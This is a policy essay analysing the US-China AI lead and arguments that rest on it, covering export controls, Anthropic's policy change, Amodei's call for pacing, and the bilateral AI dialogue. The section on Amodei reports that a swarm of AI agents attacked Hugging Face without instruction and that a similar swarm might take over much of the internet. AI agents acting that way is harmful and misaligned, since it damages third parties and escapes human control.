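The most direct test would be an experiment. Researchers could give officials or AI developers the same decision about a safety test, tell half of them that a rival is one month behind and the other half that it is a year behind, and compare their choices. A war game could make the same comparison with teams that respond to each other over several rounds. Participants in either would face none of the consequences of losing or causing a disaster, so decisions by actual companies and governments would still be important evidence.

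Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the clearest case involving a company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standards on its own.

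Anthropic's main argument resembles the race models. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

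This is good evidence that a developer weakened a safety commitment and gave competition as a reason, but weaker evidence that competition caused the change. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards without government help. A company with no close rivals would still have faced the testing and security problems. A company that wanted to keep selling new models would also have had a motive to drop the promise, with or without close rivals.

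The change also concerned a situation that Anthropic feared but said "has not yet arisen", in which a careful developer paused while others went ahead. Anthropic kept its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and promised regular public reports on risk. It also made some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same, and the July 2026 version of the policy still included an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's explanation referred to other AI developers in general and not to China, so the change is evidence about competition between companies more than between countries.

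On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Under the draft, companies would have voluntarily given the government their most advanced models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to press accounts collected in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

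The delay was short. In an order issued by 2 June, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess new models, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Rivalry with China may have delayed the review and helped shorten it, but didn't prevent it. Trump had also spoken of investment and jobs, and the public record doesn't show which concern led to the shorter period.

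Trump's reasoning doesn't fit the models well either. In the model with public information, a leader who is well ahead has more room for safety precautions. Trump cited the American lead as a reason for less oversight, and others have cited a shrinking lead as a reason for the same thing. This suggests the size of the gap had little influence on his decision, although he may have thought the lead was large but easy to lose.

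In another case, the rival was cited as a reason only after the decision. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks later said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. R1's success can't have been the reason for the revocation, since hardly anyone had seen the model yet.

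Competition has also led developers to add safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. These companies may have had other reasons, such as expecting regulation. Anthropic also added safeguards in May 2025 without waiting for its rivals, at what it calls a reasonable cost, but it warns that acting alone may not be possible for more capable models.

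## Judging policy arguments that rest on the gap

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes the remark as a simple statement of the case against slowing down. The estimate is close to what most evaluators have found, but whether every month counts depends on premises that benchmarks don't test.

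A reader can check an argument like this in four steps:

1. Write down the estimate and the recommendation, including which gap the estimate measures and when.
2. Write down every premise needed to get from one to the other.
3. Look for evidence for each premise separately.
4. Change the estimate, and find the number at which the recommendation would reverse.

Sacks's argument depends on at least four premises. A lead in models has to make the United States richer or militarily stronger. That advantage has to shrink noticeably with each month lost. The rules he opposes have to cause delays of months rather than days. And losing that much of the advantage has to be worse than the accidents or misuse the rules would prevent.

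The fourth step is often the most revealing. In July 2026, for example, Sacks supported light regulation both when he feared the United States could lose and when he said it was still ahead. If a recommendation would stay the same whatever the size of the gap, the gap isn't a reason for it, though the recommendation may be right for other reasons.

Some decisions depend on the size of the gap. 80,000 Hours expects any danger posed by the most powerful American model to come from a Chinese one about six months later. A government might want hospitals to repair their software before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. It could plan an emergency programme if it had six months, but with two weeks it would have to disconnect the weakest systems, and with five years it could wait for the hospitals to replace their equipment. It should use hacking tests of open-weight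 models from any country to estimate how long it has.

### From a better model to a stronger country

A benchmark score describes how one copy of a model performs, but what a country can do with the model also depends on how many copies its chips can run. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria's rough estimates for October 2026 put China's stock of Chinese-designed chips at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s and the American stock at more than 30 million. He also estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of almost another million H100s in data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

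Zakaria calls everyone's numbers hazy, and his interviewer treated a tenfold American advantage as the worst case. Even so, if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run at least ten times as many copies. By this measure, it is much further ahead than test scores suggest.

A shortage of chips can also cancel out the advantage of a low price. DeepSeek V4 cost at most a quarter as much as its American competitors, according to Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations. But his colleague Chris McGuire points out that DeepSeek admitted it couldn't offer V4 Pro to most customers because it didn't have enough chips.

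Which country leads in adoption depends on the measure. Horowitz notes that people download Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, more often than American ones. Yet by 80,000 Hours' figures, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Either country's lead could matter more in the long run, because other companies can build their products on free models.

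Turning a model into military power takes more steps. Before soldiers can use a general model, their armed forces have to buy access to it, approve it for secure networks, connect it to their data and equipment, test it on the intended job and train people to use it. General benchmarks don't cover any of this. Horowitz argues that power comes from good-enough systems that an organisation can deploy quickly and widely, and that the organisation also has to adapt. He gives no military data, but the few public cases fit his argument.

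In two military cases, whether a model was good enough and available seems to have mattered more than whether it was the best. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions. The model was small, American and already far from the frontier, and the researchers presumably chose it because they could download it and train it on their own material. The report doesn't show that the army used the tool in operations. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department gave contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling, although their models ranked differently on most tests.

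A country with weaker models could also gain more from them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay, divides the contest into computing power, models and applications. It predicts that China will do best in applications, because China is already ahead in most advanced manufacturing. On this view, Chinese planners can accept models one or two years behind if they build them into robots, drones and missile targeting while the better American models mostly answer questions in data centres. This is an outsider's reading of Chinese strategy, and it doesn't show that China has carried out that strategy.

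Hacking is the main exception, because the model can carry out much of it directly and needs little equipment beyond computers. A government with a much better model for finding software flaws could probably use it within weeks. Its advantage would still depend on how many copies of the model it could run and how skilled the people choosing the targets were.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and complains that people assert this step without demonstrating it. He doesn't oppose competing with China and accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. The best answer to his question is that AI may speed up its own development. If a slightly better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, a lead of months could grow into a lead of years. AI companies report that their models already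 do a good deal of their research, but so far the American lead has moved up and down instead of growing steadily.

Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI if it became that powerful. A country gains nothing by rushing to get such a system first if it can't direct the system.

### Talent, electricity and data

People who accept that American models are ahead sometimes argue that China will win anyway because it has more of what AI needs. In December 2026, Qian reviewed the most common versions of this argument and asked whether China's supposed advantages would matter if American companies temporarily slowed down.

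Her best evidence on talent is a study of Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87% were still at American institutions in 2025. Famous returnees such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, are therefore not typical. She says Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and can offer researchers fewer chips for experiments. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

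This evidence doesn't cover people who never left China. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree there and that a growing number stay to work. The United States could keep nearly everyone who had arrived by 2019 and still receive fewer newcomers each year. Qian is probably right that this would make little difference within a year or two, but it could matter a lot over ten years.

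She points out that China generates less electricity per person than the United States, but this is weak evidence because a data centre needs spare power in the right place, which a national average doesn't measure. Her stronger argument is that China can't turn more electricity into more AI while it is short of advanced chips and memory, although cheap power does help it run less efficient chips.

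How long that argument holds depends on how long the shortage lasts. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a new American think tank, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, Brown said, China could approach or even match American production of AI chips within a decade. Its larger power supply would then be a real advantage.

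Qian disputes the idea that surveillance and a closed internet give Chinese developers more training data. Developers in both countries start from much the same web pages, only about 1.1 percent of which are in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms block outside software from collecting their content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with each other.

Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining, which uses raw text, took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and would take 7 percent by late 2026, while the share for later training would rise from about 5 to 55 percent. Later training needs specialised tasks and examples, and China's industry for producing them is still young. Her argument is convincing for general models but less so for factory robots or surveillance systems, where records from Chinese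 factories and cameras may be what a developer needs.

Bauschard says that talk of an AI lead draws attention away from other strengths, such as manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances. He and Qian can both be right, because he is asking what makes a country strong, while she is asking what would change the ranking of the best models during a slowdown. Someone who cites China's electricity or engineers as a reason not to slow down for a year needs evidence that these would change the ranking within that year.

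### Chip export controls

Since the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, its estimated lead in AI has shrunk from years to months. Critics take this as evidence that the controls have failed. McGuire says the controls helped to produce the present lead, and that closing their loopholes would give the United States "a lead over China measured in years, not months". Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

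A small gap fits at least three explanations:

- The controls do little, because Chinese engineers can manage with fewer chips.
- The controls would work, but smugglers and foreign data centres get round them.
- The controls work, and without them there would be no gap at all.

We can't tell from the gap which explanation is right, because each is about what would have happened under a different policy. Evidence about chips is more useful. DeepSeek admitted that it couldn't serve V4 Pro widely, which suggests that the controls do restrict Chinese companies. American officials claim that DeepSeek trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If true, this would support the second explanation, but DeepSeek didn't state in its V4 report which chips it used for training.

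The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank from which CTS grew, has roughly estimated how large a lead the chip advantage gives American developers. According to ChinaTalk's account of its reasoning, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese developers, including what Chinese developers rent abroad. From past trends, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by training on the outputs of American models, which leaves six and a half months.

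We can use this estimate to check McGuire's prediction. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.3 months (13 ÷ 4). For a two-year lead, the United States would need a little over seven doublings, or about 170 times as much computing power as China, even if Chinese developers stopped learning from American models. If they still recovered half the lead that way, it would need far more. Astral Codex Ten estimates that each tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, so a two-year lead would take 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Ending smuggling and foreign rentals would widen the lead, but on IFP's figures probably not to several years.

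Controls on chipmaking machines could have a larger but slower effect. According to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, CTS projects that if exports of these tools stopped now, China could be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. A bill in Congress called the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its success would depend on allies, above all the Netherlands, where the main manufacturer, ASML, is based. China could also retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, as it has before. The projection comes from people who favour the policy, and one of them, Saif Khan, helped design the existing controls while in government.

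A policy that takes ten years to work can't be judged by the gap between two models released this summer. The relevant measure is how many good chips China can make, and it gives rise to a serious argument against some controls. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times column, argues that letting Chinese developers use advanced chips in foreign data centres drew their business away from China's own chipmakers. If so, ending that access would slow Chinese models now but help the Chinese chip industry later. Restricting chipmaking machines as well would reduce this side effect, so the two controls have to be judged together.

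The same column cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation had slowed Chinese progress within weeks. That would be quick for chip controls, because developers can keep using the chips they own. Losing access to rented chips and American models seems a likelier cause.

Under the fourth step, it is hard to find any gap at which supporters would drop the controls. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies the controls hold back, wrote that America's task was largely to avoid squandering its advantage in computing power. That is a reason to keep the controls whatever the gap. Opponents can also defend their view at any gap, by calling a small one proof that the controls failed and a large one proof that they aren't needed. Both sides argue more honestly when they address how much the controls slow China, what they cost American chip makers and how quickly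 China can replace what it can't buy. The American government has taken a position between the two, restricting the best chips but allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 under licence.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, Chow named three difficult questions facing Washington, including whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models in the United States. People who want restrictions have several aims, and the gap matters little to most of those aims.

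One aim of banning a model is to protect users from hidden faults, censorship or manipulation. To justify a ban on these grounds, the government would need tests showing such problems in that particular model. A model six months behind the frontier can have these problems as easily as a leading model.

Another aim of a ban is to deny Chinese developers income. A ban would do this for models that Americans use through the developer's paid service, but it would do little for models that Americans download and run themselves, since the developer earns nothing directly from those. Wide use may still help the developer win business later.

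Jessica Brandt, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, wants to punish distillation. She suggests cutting the companies responsible off from American financial markets and adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions. Cloud providers and chip sellers would then also take a risk by dealing with those companies. This policy requires proof of what a particular company did, whichever country is ahead. The size of the gap is not that proof, because a Chinese model might perform well for reasons other than distillation.

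A domestic ban does less to prevent misuse than to achieve its other aims. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people outside the United States can keep copies and run them, and foreign criminals have no reason to obey an American rule. A ban would mainly affect law-abiding American users, including some who use the models to find flaws in their own systems.

The gap affects how much a ban on Chinese models would hurt American users. They would lose little by switching if American models are much better at a similar price, but more if Chinese models are nearly as good and much cheaper. Demand for restrictions tends to be strongest just after an impressive Chinese release, which is when restrictions would hurt users most. A company could estimate its own loss by running its work on the best permitted alternative and comparing the quality and the cost.

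### Amodei's case for slowing down, and Qian's reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

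He was careful to say that pacing didn't mean stopping. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify it.

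Amodei believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so he also wants to keep their lead "as large as possible".

Since nobody Qian met in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, she concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If that is the rule, the United States can never slow down, because a larger lead would always be better. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

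Her criticism is fairer to the people she met than to Amodei. His limit can be expressed as a number, since a country seven months ahead can slow down by up to seven months. But he doesn't say how much of the lead he would be willing to use, and without that nobody can turn his limit into a plan.

President Trump rejects the idea regardless of the size of the gap. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he said "whoever wins AI wins". That reasoning assumes the contest has a finish line, which the Lowy Institute doubts.

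### How long a lead would last

The arithmetic behind Amodei's limit is simple. Measure both countries' progress against the speed at which the frontier used to move, so that a pace of 1 means a month of normal progress each month. If the leader slows and the follower doesn't, the lead shrinks by the difference:

months until the follower draws level = lead in months ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace)

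If the leader slows to half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months, and a four-month lead lasts eight. After those 14 months, the leader's models are where they would have been after seven at full speed, so the country has gained seven months for safety work. The seven-month lead lasts 28 months at three-quarters speed and seven if the leader stops completely, but the gain is seven months in each case. Amodei's limit is therefore correct if the follower keeps its pace.

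A seven-month lead is also too short for his plan. He wants an extra year or two, and the lead would give him only seven months of that. He could get the rest only if the lead were larger or China slowed down too.

China might slow down without meaning to. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers benefit from "drafting", or following closely behind American companies, much as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. They train on American models' outputs, read about methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

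Suppose drafting always removes half of the lead that the United States would otherwise have. A visible lead of seven months then means an underlying lead of 14 months. If American companies go at half speed while Chinese developers' own work continues at full speed, the underlying lead shrinks by half a month each month and runs out after 28 months. The visible lead is always half as large, so it runs out at the same time. By then the United States has gained 14 months for safety work, which is within the range Amodei wanted.

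The table compares several cases in which the leader goes at half speed:

| What the follower does | A seven-month lead lasts | A four-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up by a quarter | 9 months | 5 months |
| Keeps its pace | 14 months | 8 months |
| Keeps its own pace, but drafting recovers half the lead | 28 months | 16 months |
| Slows to three-quarters speed | 28 months | 16 months |
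| Also slows to half speed | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

In the last row, the lead doubles in calendar time because the follower now needs 14 months to make seven months' worth of progress.

We can use the same arithmetic to work out the number that nobody in Washington gave Qian, which is how large a lead the United States needs. Suppose it wants to spend a year on safety work and still be three months ahead afterward. If China keeps its pace and doesn't depend on American models, the United States needs to start with a lead of 12 + 3 = 15 months. If China does depend on them and drafting recovers half the lead, the United States needs 12 ÷ 2 + 3 = 9 months. A seven-month lead is too small in both cases. It would allow a year's delay only if China depends on American models and the United States accepts finishing about one month ahead.

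The assumption about drafting matters more here than the usual disagreement between estimates of the gap, but the evidence for it is thin. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling R1. ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence scarce, although it thinks other estimates are broadly similar. Chinese developers might also find more improvements of their own if they had fewer American ones to copy, though ChinaTalk doubts this because companies with more chips can run more experiments.

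Under this assumption, stronger defences against distillation would help less than some of the people Qian met believed. If American companies ended drafting, their visible lead would eventually rise from seven months to 14. If they then slowed to half speed, the lead would still last 28 months, the same as with drafting, because Chinese developers' own work would catch up no later. The United States would be further ahead during those months, which could be worth having.

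Half speed is also a far larger slowdown than most proposals involve. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the concrete demands of AI safety groups in 2025 would affect the American position by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If a rule slowed American companies by 2 percent and China kept its pace, a seven-month lead would last 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 months, or 29 years. Whether the lead is four months or eight therefore matters little when judging rules of that size.

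Limits on computing power would reduce the lead once instead of shrinking it every month. IFP estimates that if American developers gave up half of their chips, they would lose one doubling of their advantage, which is worth a little over three months of the 13-month lead.

All of these calculations assume that AI progresses by the same amount each month. If AI speeds up its own development, the leading country may extend its lead faster than past trends imply, so it could lose more by slowing down than the table shows. The danger that Amodei wants time to prepare for would also arrive sooner.

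### The dialogue between the United States and China

The table's last two rows would need China's cooperation. The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI more regularly in autumn 2026. Their negotiators discussed it at trade talks in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

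China published nearly the same text the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording when asked about the name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The texts also differed on the date of another meeting, which was to take place by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

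In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

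By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as established and the channel as still in preparation. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such an exchange would be useful for any later agreement, because neither government could check the other's safety promises without some shared way to test models.

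Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the two men accepted. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November as planned.

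Neither government has promised to slow down. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Someone who argues for an American slowdown can't yet assume that China would join it. The incident channel would be worth having even if China never did.

McGuire thinks the narrow gap limits what the talks can achieve, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a larger American lead might make China more willing to accept limits. But it could also make China more suspicious. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's second step relies on keeping China as far behind as possible, and his third relies on China's trust, so progress on one could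 make the other harder.
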